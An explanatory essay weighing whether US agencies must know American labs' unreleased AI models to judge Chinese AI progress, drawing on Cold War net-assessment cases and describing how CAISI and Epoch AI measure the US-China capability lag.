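# Judging foreign AI progress without knowing your own country's unreleased AI

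## The claim and the background it needs

Companies in the United States and China build nearly all of the world's most capable artificial intelligence systems, and officials in Washington want to know how far apart the two countries are. The usual method is to compare the systems that each country's companies have released. But American laboratories use their newest systems internally for weeks or months before releasing them, and the government often does not know what those systems can do. This is the basis for the claim that American intelligence agencies cannot judge Chinese AI unless they also know about American laboratories' unreleased systems.

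The problem arises whenever a Chinese laboratory releases a strong model, as the start-up Moonshot AI did when it announced Kimi K3 on July 16, 2026. In Moonshot's own test results, Kimi K3 beat Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 of 35 tests, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on 12, according to *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* by the newsletter writer scaling01 (2026). Customers could already use all three American models, but Anthropic and OpenAI apparently had newer ones. The America First Policy Institute's *Under the Radar* (2026) cites reports that Anthropic had finished training a successor to Mythos, its strongest model, in late June. OpenAI was testing a pre-release model that summer, according to a company blog post mentioned on a Stanford podcast, the Freeman Spogli Institute's *Anthropic, OpenAI, and the New Frontier of Artificial Intelligence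 in National Security*.

An analyst judging how far Kimi K3 lags would first have to choose between two points of comparison. The American public frontier is the most capable models that American laboratories have released for general use, and the domestic frontier is the most capable models they hold, released or not. Kimi K3 could be close to one and far from the other.

### Three versions of the claim

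People who say that agencies need to know the domestic frontier can mean at least three things by it.

One claim is about measurement. The internal gap is the lag between the best models each side holds, released or not, and an agency that knows only one side's best models cannot compute it. From released models alone, the agency can compute only the public gap, which is how many months Chinese released models trail American released models of equal capability. The measurement claim is nearly true by definition. But an agency may not need the exact figure. It might get close enough by estimating the release delay, the time between a model working inside a laboratory and its general release, and correcting the public gap for it.

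Even people who know the American side well tend not to say which of the two gaps they mean. On the Stanford podcast, Tarun Chhabra of Anthropic put the American lead at six to nine months, and Sasha Baker of OpenAI at around six. Neither said whether they were counting unreleased models.

Another version of the claim is that a foreign release has no clear meaning until someone compares it with the domestic frontier. Suppose a Chinese laboratory publishes a training method that halves the cost of a model. The laboratory is catching up if American laboratories found the same method a year ago and kept quiet, but it has overtaken them on that point if they never found it. The published paper would be identical in both cases, so an analyst who cannot see inside American laboratories could not tell which had happened.

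The boldest version of the claim predicts that agencies with only public information will repeatedly err in the same direction. On its own, missing the best American models would lead them to understate the American lead, but Chinese laboratories have unreleased models too. If both sides held their models back for equally long, the two delays would cancel, and the gap between public models would equal the gap between internal ones.

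That case shows why the three versions can be true or false independently. If the delays were equal, the agency's estimates would be right, so the prediction of systematic error would be false. The measurement claim would still be true, because the agency could not confirm that the delays matched. The interpretation claim could be false even if the agency got the number of months wrong every time, because much of what officials want to know about a foreign model, such as whether it can help someone break into a power company's network, depends on that model alone. An analyst who knows roughly how long laboratories hold models back could also avoid systematic error by allowing for the delay, without seeing any of the models.

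All three versions make knowledge of the domestic frontier necessary for some judgement. None of them makes it sufficient.

### Models, weights and tests

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability anyone has reached. Training one means adjusting its internal values, called parameters or weights, until the model performs well. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion of them. Anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run the model.

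Some developers release open-weight models, publishing the weights so that anyone can download, run and modify them. Others keep their models closed, holding the weights on their own servers and selling access through an app or an application programming interface (API), which lets a customer's software send queries. Many of the leading Chinese models are open-weight, while the best American ones are closed. An American agency can therefore download Moonshot's Kimi K3 and test it on its own premises without permission, but to examine an unreleased model from a company in San Francisco, it needs that company's cooperation or a legal power to compel it. The agency still can't learn from the download what Moonshot has kept unreleased.

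Access also matters for distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Chhabra said Chinese developers owe much of their present position to distilling American models, though distillation alone does not bring them level with the frontier. A laboratory can distil only a model it can query, so an unreleased American model is largely out of reach unless someone steals it.

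Most comparisons between models use benchmarks. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers, so that different models' scores can be compared. The 35 tests in Moonshot's announcement were benchmarks, and Moonshot chose which ones to publish.

Laboratories delay releasing models for practical and competitive reasons. According to the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to the Trump administration, engineers need weeks to train a new model to refuse harmful requests, build the infrastructure that makes it affordable to run, and improve it on tasks that customers care about. OpenAI announced its reasoning model o3 in December 2024 and released it four months later. Delaney and Acharya (2025), in *The Hidden AI Frontier*, add a competitive motive. A model that speeds up AI research is worth more to its owner if rivals cannot buy access to it, so the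 incentive to withhold models grows as they get better at research.

A company may also hold back a model because it is dangerous. Anthropic at first withheld Mythos from the public because of its hacking ability and gave early access to organisations that could use it to fix weaknesses in their own systems. A restricted release like this leaves some outsiders knowing more than they can publish. JPMorganChase's *Beyond the Benchmarks*, a 2026 report on competition between the two countries, uses only public sources and, according to a footnote, leaves out whatever the bank learned from testing Mythos.

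### Developers and agencies

In *Prepared, Not Paralyzed* (2025), the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, lists Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and xAI as leading American laboratories. The list leaves out companies with nothing on the market. One of these, Safe Superintelligence, which the OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever helped to start, has never released a model, and the America First Policy Institute says the government has no visibility into it. The best-known Chinese developers are DeepSeek, Moonshot, Z.ai and Alibaba. *Red Lines* (2026), a study of the security risks of Chinese AI, counts at least seven Chinese developers with formidable systems.

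Four government bodies matter most here, and only two of them belong to the world of intelligence.

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is part of the US Commerce Department. It began in 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute and took its present name in June 2025. OpenAI and Anthropic have voluntarily let it test models before release. The White House's *2025 AI Action Plan* also assigned it to evaluate frontier models from China, so CAISI is unusual in handling both American and Chinese models. Its British counterpart, the AI Security Institute (UK AISI), is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology and has also had early access to models from OpenAI and Anthropic.

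The National Security Agency (NSA) intercepts foreign communications and protects the government's most sensitive networks. It gained a role in testing American AI in June 2026, when Executive Order 14409 required it, the Treasury and other agencies to develop classified benchmarks of hacking ability. The government will use the benchmarks to decide which new models to ask to see early.

The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) coordinates the US intelligence agencies, including the NSA and the CIA, and publishes their joint view of threats each year. The 2026 edition called China "the most capable competitor" in AI, according to The Cipher Brief's *The AI Race Won't Be Won by the Best Model*. Such a judgement compares China with the United States, whether or not the agencies have good information about American AI.

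### Who has argued for it

The clearest statement of the claim in print is one sentence in *Dominating AI Requires Understanding AI*, by the law scholars Frazier and Rozenshtein (2026). They propose that the president survey the frontier laboratories every quarter about their most capable models, including those that the laboratories use only internally. The legal basis would be the Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era law that lets the president collect confidential information about the country's industrial base. Their main worry is that a laboratory will announce something powerful that the government is unprepared for. The sentence that states the claim adds that the survey would help the government assess how far the United States remains ahead of its adversaries. This is a mild form of the measurement claim, since Frazier and Rozenshtein don't say that judgement is impossible without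 the information.

Soon after the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek startled Washington in January 2025, former secretary of state Condoleezza Rice and intelligence scholar Amy Zegart observed in a piece for Fox News that American spy agencies have always focused on foreign countries. As a result, the agencies never built a strong capability to determine how American technology compares with that of other countries. Their complaint covers technology in general and would apply even if American laboratories published everything. *Lessons for U.S. Intelligence from the 'DeepSeek Surprise'*, an opinion piece in The Cipher Brief from the same months, recommended regular net assessments (structured comparisons of one's own side with a rival) that draw on what private companies know.

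Tim Fist of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, made a more detailed proposal in testimony to a House committee in April 2025. Fist (2025) wanted a dedicated government team to predict the capabilities of unreleased models from research papers, code and indirect signs, and to combine material from the intelligence agencies with information from the top American developers. The second task fits the claim better than his diagnosis of the DeepSeek episode does. DeepSeek had published its research, and its reliance on American chips was publicly known. In his account, Washington lacked people who could make sense of this quickly, and he thought the team would need staff who had worked on frontier-scale models themselves. Expertise and inside knowledge are hard to separate here, because most people with that experience got it inside the laboratories.

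The best argument for the interpretation claim comes from *Defense Against the AI Dark Arts* (Zelikow, Cuéllar and colleagues, 2024), which is about hostile states that might train models specifically to cause harm. Zelikow and colleagues want governments to build such models too, under strict security, much as vaccine researchers work with live pathogens. They write that this may be the best way to learn the indicators that others are doing the same work, which intelligence collectors can then look for. This is plausible, because a team that has built something knows what data, equipment and people it takes. But the paper does not apply the argument to the gap between American and Chinese models, and the knowledge it describes would come more from the government's own experiments, with the companies' help, than from a list of what laboratories have on their servers.

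The Center for a New American Security gives a related reason to look inside American laboratories. It argues that foreign and open-weight models reliably show a capability soon after a frontier model first does. Testing an American model before release therefore previews what Chinese models will soon do. If the pattern holds, an agency can use the domestic frontier for forecasting even if it never tries to measure the gap.

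A larger group of writers wants the government to see unreleased models for reasons that have little to do with judging China. Delaney and Acharya say policymakers are "flying blind," but the dangers they describe are theft, sabotage and models that misbehave. The America First Policy Institute lists four problems with undisclosed models, including theft and misuse by laboratory employees, but not misjudging a rival. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) bases its argument on the risks of the internal use itself. These writers support the premise that officials see too little of their own country's most advanced AI, but it would be a stretch to count them as supporters of the claim.

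Neither these writers nor those who place the difficulty elsewhere reject the claim outright. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, devote a section to measuring the American lead, but nearly every question in it is about China's models, its chip production, or its chances of stealing American weights. They treat the American side as more or less known. The Heritage Foundation's *America Needs a “China Tech Power Report” To Fight the New Cold War* likewise assumes that the missing knowledge is about China. The RAND researcher Lennart Heim, in *Chinese AI Will Match America's*, doubts that comparing models at one moment is very informative, because the American advantage in total computing power matters more. Langan Riekhof and Lin (2026), in *Anticipating and Navigating Strategic Technological Surprise*, write that DeepSeek was a shock because it overturned an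 assumption that China could not produce competitive AI at scale. Better information about American laboratories would not obviously have corrected that assumption.

One episode is some evidence against the bolder versions of the claim. Before OpenAI released its first reasoning model in 2024, it told senior American officials, including some on the National Security Council, that it believed it was four to six months ahead of its competitors. Katrina Mulligan of OpenAI described the briefing at a conference in June 2025, The Washington Times (2025) reported. DeepSeek matched the advance about five months later, so the estimate was good. By Mulligan's account, both the government and OpenAI were still jolted, because they had expected the first laboratory to catch up to be American.

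## Net assessment and its Cold War record

When OpenAI told officials in 2024 that it was four to six months ahead, it was comparing its own models, which it knew from the inside, with others it could only guess at. During the Cold War, the Pentagon had an office whose job was to make this kind of comparison between American and Soviet forces. Its staff called the work net assessment, and Andrew Marshall, the first director, ran the office for 41 years.

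The Cold War also left a record against which to test the claim. Historians can now compare American forecasts with what the Soviet Union really had, and they can often tell how much the forecasters knew about secret American programmes. If ignorance of one's own side ruins such judgements, it should have caused some of the worst Cold War errors.

### How a net assessment works

Marshall described the nature and scope of net assessments in an August 1972 memorandum, written while he worked for the National Security Council (NSC), which advises the president. He wanted a careful comparison of American weapons, forces and policies with those of other countries. Besides weapons counts, this would cover how each side trained and supplied its troops, how it designed and bought equipment, and how well everything was likely to work in practice. He warned that methods for doing this barely existed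 and that the data were full of problems.

An assessor begins by choosing which competition to study. "The United States against the Soviet Union" is too broad, so Marshall's office studied narrower ones, such as a land war in Central Europe or the balance between the two navies. The choice was partly political. In *Program for National Net Assessment*, written while officials were still settling the wording of a government-wide programme, Marshall (1973) advised against negotiating a definitive list of topics in advance, because that would have closed off options for national security adviser Henry Kissinger.

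The assessor then has to describe both sides in the same terms. In the early 1960s, American estimates credited the Soviet army with 175 divisions, while the US Army had 16, even though the Soviet army had only about twice as many soldiers as the US Army. *How Much Is Enough?* (1971), by Alain Enthoven and Wayne Smith, who worked in the Pentagon at the time, describes how Pentagon analysts used American costs to find the mistake. They calculated the cost of equipping 175 divisions to the American standard and found that the Soviet Union could not plausibly have paid it. A Soviet division turned out to be much smaller than an American one, and many Soviet divisions existed mainly on paper until mobilisation.

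Measuring both sides in the same units can still mislead. In a now-declassified memorandum (Department of Defense, 1974), a reader of a draft naval assessment agreed with its message but called its measures "still rather crude" and easy to attack. The reader also questioned how the draft described the two navies' missions. This objection was serious because the Soviet Union had built its navy largely to keep American carriers and submarines away from its shores, so comparing the fleets ship for ship gave a poor idea of which navy could do its job.

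Next the assessor looks for trends and for asymmetries, where the two sides differ in kind. The Soviet Union, for example, spent far more than the United States on defending its airspace. Marshall saw an opportunity to build a new American bomber, which would push Moscow into spending still more on defences that could not threaten American territory. Trends mattered as much as the current balance. The Department of Defense's *Director of Net Assessment* defines the director's job as comparing "the standing, trends, and future prospects" of American military capabilities with those of other countries, to identify threats and opportunities as they emerge.

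A net assessment also covers how each side sees the balance, because deterrence depends on what the rival's leaders believe. Soviet planners scored weapons by their own formulas and worried about their own scenarios, so a balance that looked even in Washington could look quite different in Moscow.

Marshall wanted a diagnosis of where each side was efficient or inefficient, without recommendations on the size or structure of American forces. This protected the work, because if the office had told the secretary of defense which ships to buy, the Navy and its rivals would have read every comparison as an attempt to influence the budget.

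For AI, only some parts of the procedure require knowledge of the domestic frontier. An analyst comparing the best models on each side needs it to complete the description, but one comparing how quickly the two countries' armed forces adopt AI can nearly ignore a model that no soldier can use yet. Part of the dispute over the claim is therefore about which competition matters.

### Why intelligence agencies estimated only the foreign side

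American intelligence agencies did not normally do net assessments. Congress created the CIA in 1947 to deal with foreign intelligence, and the armed services kept information about American forces to themselves. Commanders did not want a civilian agency evaluating their war plans. Intelligence chiefs also avoided the work because rating American bombers against Soviet ones would have meant taking sides between the services.

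The arrangement caused trouble almost at once. In 1952 the NSC wanted to know how much damage the Soviet Union could do to the United States. The answer depended on American air defences as well as Soviet bombers, and the CIA's director, Walter Bedell Smith, reported that there was no machinery for combining information about the two. The NSC turned to special committees. The longest-lived was the Net Evaluation Subcommittee, whose staff of officers studied the likely course of a nuclear war until President Johnson abolished the subcommittee in 1965.

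President Nixon revived the idea. The National Security Council's *National Security Study Memorandum 178* (1973) ordered a paper on how to run a series of national net assessments. Nixon then approved a standing committee, described in the Office of the Historian's *National Security Decision Memorandum 224*. Its members came from the State and Defense Departments and included the Director of Central Intelligence, and a member of the NSC staff chaired it. The committee could therefore get facts about American forces from the Pentagon and about Soviet forces from the intelligence director.

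The permanent office went to the Pentagon later in 1973. According to a commentary from the Center for a New American Security (2025), Kissinger and Defense Secretary James Schlesinger agreed to set it up there to give the secretary independent assessments of the competition with the Soviet Union.

An analyst in 1973 who lacked a fact about American forces could therefore hope to get it from another part of the government. Private companies hold the equivalent facts about unreleased AI models, and agencies rely on voluntary agreements, contracts and a few legal powers to learn them. This obstacle, which Marshall never faced on the same scale, is a good reason to take the claim more seriously for AI than for tanks.

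### The office since March 2025

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the Office of Net Assessment closed on March 13, 2025. His memo reassigned the staff and cancelled related contracts, according to Breaking Defense's *Hegseth ‘disestablishing’ Office of Net Assessment, Pentagon’s strategic analysis specialists* (2025). In a statement that Small Wars Journal (2025) reprinted, the Pentagon also promised a plan to rebuild the office in line with the department's priorities.

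The office's current status is less clear. The Washington Post reported in October 2025 that Hegseth had restored the office but downgraded it and given it a smaller budget. Yet a list of key officials from the Department of Defense (2026), current as of August, still places the director's post under "Former and Disestablished Positions" and gives March 13, 2025 as the last day of the final director, James Baker. Both accounts could be true if a smaller unit now exists without a director who advises the secretary as Marshall did. It is not publicly known whether that unit studies AI.

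CAISI may be the closest thing to a net assessment office for AI. In June 2025 the Commerce Department told it to assess international competition as well as individual AI systems. Because it tests both American and Chinese models, it can describe both sides in the same terms. But judging how Chinese leaders see the balance, or how a laboratory's habits affect its costs, requires different work from testing models. In 2023 a group of senators proposed an Office of Global Competition Analysis to make these broader comparisons across AI and other technologies. No American office is publicly known to produce a full net assessment of AI today.

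### The Soviet atomic bomb

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb on August 29, 1949. In July 1948 the CIA had estimated that the earliest remotely possible date was mid-1950 and the most probable was mid-1953. On September 20, 1949, three weeks after the test, a CIA office repeated both dates in a memorandum. American aircraft had already collected radioactive debris from the explosion, but apparently nobody had told that office.

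Atomic secrecy did keep Americans from knowing the size of their own arsenal. The United States had only 13 bombs in mid-1947. Officials guarded the number so closely that President Truman received his first formal briefing on it that April, and military planners had been drafting war plans without it. This is a very good example of the measurement claim, because nearly anyone in Washington could say that the Soviet Union had no bombs, but very few knew the American number they needed to state the gap.

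The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 placed nearly all technical information about the bomb under special secrecy rules. General Leslie Groves, who had run the Manhattan Project, also kept its foreign intelligence unit under his own control for a while. In October 1946, analysts at the CIA's predecessor made their first estimate of when the Soviets would have a bomb, apparently without the unit's files. They expected one between 1950 and 1953. The unit's staff and files moved to the agency early in 1947. The forecasts should then have improved if a lack of American knowledge had been the main problem, but the most probable date settled at mid-1953, the late end of the earlier range.

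People with full access to the American programme also disagreed with each other. Groves thought the Soviet Union might need twenty years to build a bomb. Vannevar Bush and James Conant, who oversaw the wartime research, advised in September 1944 that a capable country could catch up in three or four. Walter Carpenter, the president of DuPont, which had built the plutonium plant at Hanford, told officials in June 1945 that the Soviet Union would need at least four or five years to build a similar plant. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb, which used plutonium, four years after the first American test.

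Groves and Carpenter differed mostly over the Soviet Union. Groves had a low opinion of Soviet industry and believed that the United States and Britain had bought up nearly all the world's good uranium ore. He did not foresee how much ore the Soviet Union would extract from eastern Germany and Czechoslovakia, often with forced labour. CIA analysts also treated uranium as a bottleneck. This mistake counts against the claim because it came only from ignorance of the Soviet Union, and learning more about the work at Los Alamos would not have corrected it.

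Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos, gave Soviet intelligence the design of the American plutonium bomb, and the first Soviet bomb was a copy. The historian David Holloway, in *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994), estimates that spying saved the Soviet programme a year or two. Without it the test might have come in 1950 or 1951, still well before mid-1953. But an analyst trying to predict the date needed to know what had leaked, which meant knowing about both the American and Soviet programmes. Similarly, a forecast about a Chinese AI laboratory can depend on whether it has stolen an American model's weights or distilled its outputs.

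American knowledge was most useful after the Soviet test. The Air Force had practised detecting nuclear explosions from a distance during the American tests in the Pacific in 1948. When its aircraft collected debris in September 1949, scientists could recognise the remains of a plutonium bomb and work out roughly when it had exploded, because American tests had produced similar debris. A panel that included Bush and J. Robert Oppenheimer reviewed the evidence and agreed. This supports the claim that knowing your own country's work helps you interpret foreign evidence, at least when that evidence is a physical trace rather than a model that analysts can download and test.

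### The missile gap

In August 1957 the Soviet Union tested the R-7, the first intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), and two months later it used the same rocket to launch Sputnik. American officials began to fear that the Soviet Union would soon have far more long-range missiles than the United States, and John F. Kennedy campaigned on this "missile gap" in 1960. The American intelligence agencies' joint estimates of Soviet missile numbers, since declassified, fell as the supposed danger approached.

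| Date of estimate | Soviet ICBM force expected |
|---|---|
| August 1958 | about 500 by 1961 or 1962 |
| February 1960 | 140 to 200 by mid-1961 |
| June 1961 | 50 to 100 by mid-1961 |
| September 1961 | 10 to 25 launchers already in place |

The Soviet Union had four operational launchers, all at a base near Plesetsk in the north. Even the September figure was too high, and the 1958 forecast was more than a hundred times the actual number.

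The intelligence agencies, the Pentagon and the relevant committees of Congress all had good information about how many missiles the United States had and planned to build. The error came from how little they could see of Soviet territory. U-2 spy planes had photographed only part of the country before the Soviet Union shot one down in May 1960, and the Corona satellites did not return their first pictures until that August. By September 1961 analysts had enough satellite coverage to cut the estimate sharply. The missile gap is the clearest of the three cases against the claim, because the comparison was badly wrong even though the American figures were right.

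Secrecy at home did make the public argument worse. Senator Stuart Symington, a former secretary of the Air Force, accused the Eisenhower administration of playing down the Soviet threat. Eisenhower could not answer him fully without revealing the U-2 flights. But Symington was unaware of an American intelligence source, not of an advanced American missile.

Budget interests also influenced the estimates, much as Marshall would later have feared. In the June 1961 estimate, Air Force intelligence maintained that the Soviets had at least 120 missiles, while the Navy's intelligence chief thought they had only about ten. The Air Force wanted money for its own ICBMs, and the Navy had a competing submarine-launched missile. Both services had the same data about the United States and much the same evidence about the Soviet Union.

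Knowledge of the American programme may even have made the forecast worse. Soviet leaders decided that the R-7 was too big and awkward to deploy widely. They built large numbers of shorter-range missiles aimed at Europe and waited for a better ICBM. The first American ICBM, the Atlas, was clumsy and slow to fuel, but the Air Force went on to deploy more than a hundred of them, and it was natural to expect the Soviet Union to do the same with the R-7.

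The errors later changed direction. In 1974 the strategist Albert Wohlstetter reviewed the Pentagon's forecasts of Soviet strategic forces and found that for much of the 1960s they had mostly been too low. By then American officials knew their own missile force in detail and satellites were counting Soviet launchers quite well, but officials could not see how many more the Soviet Union intended to build. An agency that knew about its own country's unreleased AI could likewise misjudge a rival for ten years, overestimating it at first and then underestimating it. Because the Pentagon's forecasters had inside information about American forces, their errors do not refute the prediction that agencies without such information will keep understating the American lead.

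### The Soviet biological weapons programme

President Nixon ended the American biological weapons programme in November 1969, and in 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union signed a treaty banning such weapons. The Soviet Union then secretly expanded its programme. It hid much of the work inside Biopreparat, which looked like a civilian network of laboratories and drug factories. Milton Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas, in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program* (2012), describe an enterprise that came to employ tens of thousands of people.

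American analysts had suspicions but little proof. They argued more about whether an offensive programme existed than about numbers, so there is no forecast to compare with the outcome as neatly as in the other two cases. In 1975 The Boston Globe reported that American satellites had photographed suspicious plants with tall incinerator stacks and cold-storage bunkers. In April 1979 anthrax escaped from a military facility in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The CIA suspected an accident at a weapons plant, while the Soviet government blamed contaminated meat. Some American scientists found the Soviet explanation plausible. One of them, the biologist Matthew Meselson, later led the team that disproved it, showing in 1994 that most victims had been in a narrow zone downwind of the facility.

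The full scale of the Soviet biological weapons programme became clear only after October 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain. By the usual account, the programme he described was about ten times as large as Western governments had suspected.

This failure is hard to blame on ignorance of the American side, because officials knew the United States had no stock of biological weapons after the early 1970s. The Soviets kept their program secret, and a vaccine plant can look much like a plant for growing anthrax, so the matter stayed unsettled until a defector resolved it.

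Still, knowledge of the old American programme could have helped in places. Secret American trials in the Pacific in the 1960s had suggested that biological weapons could work over very large areas. An analyst who had seen those results would have found it easier to believe that the Soviet military wanted such weapons. When the United States gave them up, American officials argued publicly that they had little military value to a country with nuclear weapons. An analyst who knew only that argument could easily have been misled into supposing that Soviet generals would agree.

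Zelikow and colleagues argue that building dangerous AI systems under strict security would teach a government what to look for abroad. The case gives their argument some support. People who knew what a biological weapons plant needed could see the significance of stacks and cold-storage bunkers, and the United States stopped producing such experts when it stopped making the weapons. But when a factory had a believable civilian purpose, even experts could only suspect what it was for.

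Another American secret may have affected the Soviet programme. Raymond Garthoff, a former diplomat and CIA analyst, has written that the FBI used double agents to persuade Moscow that the United States was secretly continuing its biological weapons work. The operation's effect is uncertain, and Soviet leaders had other reasons to distrust American promises. But if it did encourage the Soviet programme, analysts who didn't know about the operation were missing one cause of Soviet behaviour, and they would not have found it in any list of American weapons.

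### Mirror-imaging

Analysts used the Atlas missile and the arguments for giving up biological weapons to picture how a sensible government would behave, but the Soviet government behaved differently. They made the error of mirror-imaging, which is assuming that a rival thinks or builds as one's own side does. According to The Strategy Bridge's *National Styles, Strategic Empathy, and Cold War Nuclear Strategy* (2022), American analysts in the early Cold War "routinely transferred judgment to Soviet decision-makers" and persistently misdiagnosed the threat as a result.

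This is a serious objection to the claim. If knowing one's own programme tempts people to assume that a rival's is similar, showing intelligence analysts the best American models might make their judgement of China worse. An analyst who learns that American laboratories hold back their strongest models for several months might assume that Chinese laboratories do too. One who learns how much computing power an American laboratory needed for some advance might dismiss a Chinese laboratory's report that it needed less. Chinese developers may also have different goals. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* describes them as pursuing other kinds of progress, because of constraints on their industry and the government's priorities. An analyst who has seen the best American models could easily judge Chinese developers only by the kind of progress that American laboratories care about.

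The objection is right that inside knowledge can do harm, but ignorance gives little protection. People who know little about their own side's programme still have a picture of it, usually vague and outdated, and can project that just as easily. Soviet scientists projected their own programme onto the United States. Ken Alibek, a senior figure in Biopreparat, recalls in his memoir *Biohazard* (1999) that he and his colleagues assumed the Americans were hiding a similar one. He changed his mind after he visited former American weapons sites in December 1991 and found no such programme.

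Finding an asymmetry also takes good information about both sides. The Pentagon analysts who challenged the figure of 175 Soviet divisions began by assuming, as mirror-imaging would suggest, that a Soviet division was like an American one. They discovered that this was false because they knew in detail what an American division cost. With only a rough idea of that cost, they would have found no contradiction. The remedy for mirror-imaging is to use one's own side as a baseline and look for where the rival departs from it.

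Warnings about mirror-imaging can also lead to errors. In 1976 the CIA's director, George H. W. Bush, invited a group of outside experts known as Team B to challenge the agency's estimates of Soviet strategy. Team B accused CIA analysts, with some justification, of assuming that Soviet leaders thought like Americans. But it then treated Soviet ambition as a reason to expect more weapons than the evidence supported. It expected the Soviet Union to have about 500 Backfire bombers by early 1984, and the actual number was less than half that.

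## How the public gap is measured

Analysts can compare two countries' AI models by giving them the same tests, whereas Pentagon analysts comparing Soviet and American divisions first needed a unit that meant the same thing on both sides. The hard part of comparing AI models is turning thousands of test results into a statement such as "China is eight months behind."

Nearly every measurement of the lag uses the same method. An evaluator scores many models on many tasks and reduces each model's results to one capability number. The evaluator then plots each country's best models by release date and finds when the leading country reached the trailing country's current level. The time since that date is the lag. The evaluator's choices in this process can change the result by several months.

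### One number per model

Models aren't all given the same tests, so a model could have a higher average score just because it wasn't given the hard ones. CAISI addresses this with a method from item response theory, which psychologists developed for grading students. The method treats each model as a student and each benchmark task as an exam question.

CAISI (2026) described the method in its May evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open-weight model that DeepSeek had released in April. Each model has a capability, θ, and each task has a difficulty, δ. The probability that the model solves the task is

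σ(θ − δ), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)).

If a model's capability θ equals a task's difficulty δ, the model succeeds half the time. Its chance of success approaches 100% as θ rises above δ and zero as θ falls below it. Nobody can observe θ or δ directly, so CAISI estimates them from a grid of how each model did on each task. A computer searches for the values of θ and δ that best reproduce the grid.

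Because every task has its own difficulty, a model can get a score without taking every test. CAISI ran V4 on only some of the problems in its main hacking benchmark and estimated the rest. A score based on fewer tasks has a wider margin of error. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), for example, bases Kimi K3's overall hacking score on one benchmark of 41 tasks.

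CAISI reports capability in points, much like chess Elo ratings. A 400-point lead means ten times the odds of solving a task, where the odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. V4 scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, the strongest American model in the comparison, scored 1,260. GPT-5.5's 460-point lead means its odds of solving a task are 10^(460/400), or about 14, times those of V4.

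On a task that V4 solves half the time, its odds are 1 to 1 and GPT-5.5's are 14 to 1, so GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93% of the time. On a harder task that V4 solves one time in ten, GPT-5.5 should succeed about 61% of the time. Each score has a margin of error of 28 points, so the true ratio of GPT-5.5's odds to V4's could plausibly be from about 11 to 18.

The factor of 14 applies to a single task. Averages over a whole benchmark differ by less, because most benchmarks include some tasks that both models nearly always solve and some that neither can solve. On the hacking benchmark, V4 solved 32% of the problems and GPT-5.5 solved 71%, so GPT-5.5's odds of success were only about five times V4's.

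The formula also assumes that one number can describe a model's ability at everything. CAISI's December 2025 results for Kimi K2 Thinking, an earlier Moonshot model, fit that assumption badly. Kimi K2 Thinking scored 93% on a set of competition mathematics problems, and OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 92%. But on Cybench, a hacking test, Kimi K2 Thinking solved 40% of the tasks and GPT-5 solved 74%. Any single score for Kimi K2 Thinking would be too low for mathematics or too high for hacking, by an amount that depends on how many tests of each kind the evaluator includes.

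CAISI deals with this by giving equal weight to five fields: hacking, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics. It also chose its tests before seeing V4's results, so it could not pick the ones that favored American models. In May, the abstract reasoning test produced one of the largest American leads, with GPT-5.5 at 79% and V4 at 46%. But CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), published in July, has no abstract reasoning test. Part of any narrowing of the gap between the two reports could therefore come from the change in tests.

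### From points to months

The May report's estimate of "about 8 months" comes from comparing V4 with GPT-5, an older American model that performed similarly. OpenAI released GPT-5 on August 7, 2025, and DeepSeek released V4 eight and a half months later, on April 24, 2026. CAISI also drew a straight trend line through each country's record-setting models, and the American line ran roughly eight months ahead of the Chinese one. By DeepSeek's own tests, V4 was only about two months behind, largely because DeepSeek chose different benchmarks.

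Random error in the scores has little effect on the lag. If GPT-5 also scored about 800 points, the American frontier rose 460 points in the eight and a half months before GPT-5.5 was released, or about 54 points a month. An error of 28 points in V4's score would then shift the lag by about two weeks. The rule for choosing the starting date can shift the lag by much more.

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines many benchmarks into an index on which GPT-5 scores 150. On Epoch's figures from September 2026, V4 scores 149.2, so a separate index agrees with CAISI that the two models are about equally capable. But there are at least three ways to turn that match into a lag:

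| Rule, applied to V4's score on Epoch's index | Clock starts | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| When did the matching American model come out? | August 7, 2025 (GPT-5) | 8.5 months |
| When did American models move clearly past that level? | October 7, 2025 (GPT-5 Pro) | 6.5 months |
| When did the American trend line reach that level? | mid-July 2025 | just over 9 months |

Epoch AI uses a version of the middle rule to compare the two countries. For each day, it takes the best Chinese model and calculates how long ago the leading American model was last no better than it, treating scores within one point as equal. From 2023 to the end of 2025, the lag averaged seven months and ranged from four to 14.

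V4 may not have been the best Chinese model when it appeared. It was the most capable one CAISI had tested, but Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, released four days earlier, scored 151.0 on Epoch's index. Measured from Kimi K2.6 using Epoch's rule, China's lag on the day of V4's release was about five months.

The measured gap also depends on how sure an evaluator wants to be before declaring that one model has caught up with another. *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (Edwards and Emberson, 2026) uses Epoch's index to compare open-weight models with closed ones. Edwards and Emberson repeatedly resampled the benchmark results and recalculated every score to see how much the rankings depended on the particular tests. They counted an open model as having caught up if it beat the older closed model in at least 5% of the recalculations. This lenient standard gave an average lag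 of four months for January to May 2026. The lag rose to six months when Epoch required the open model's main score to be higher than the closed model's.

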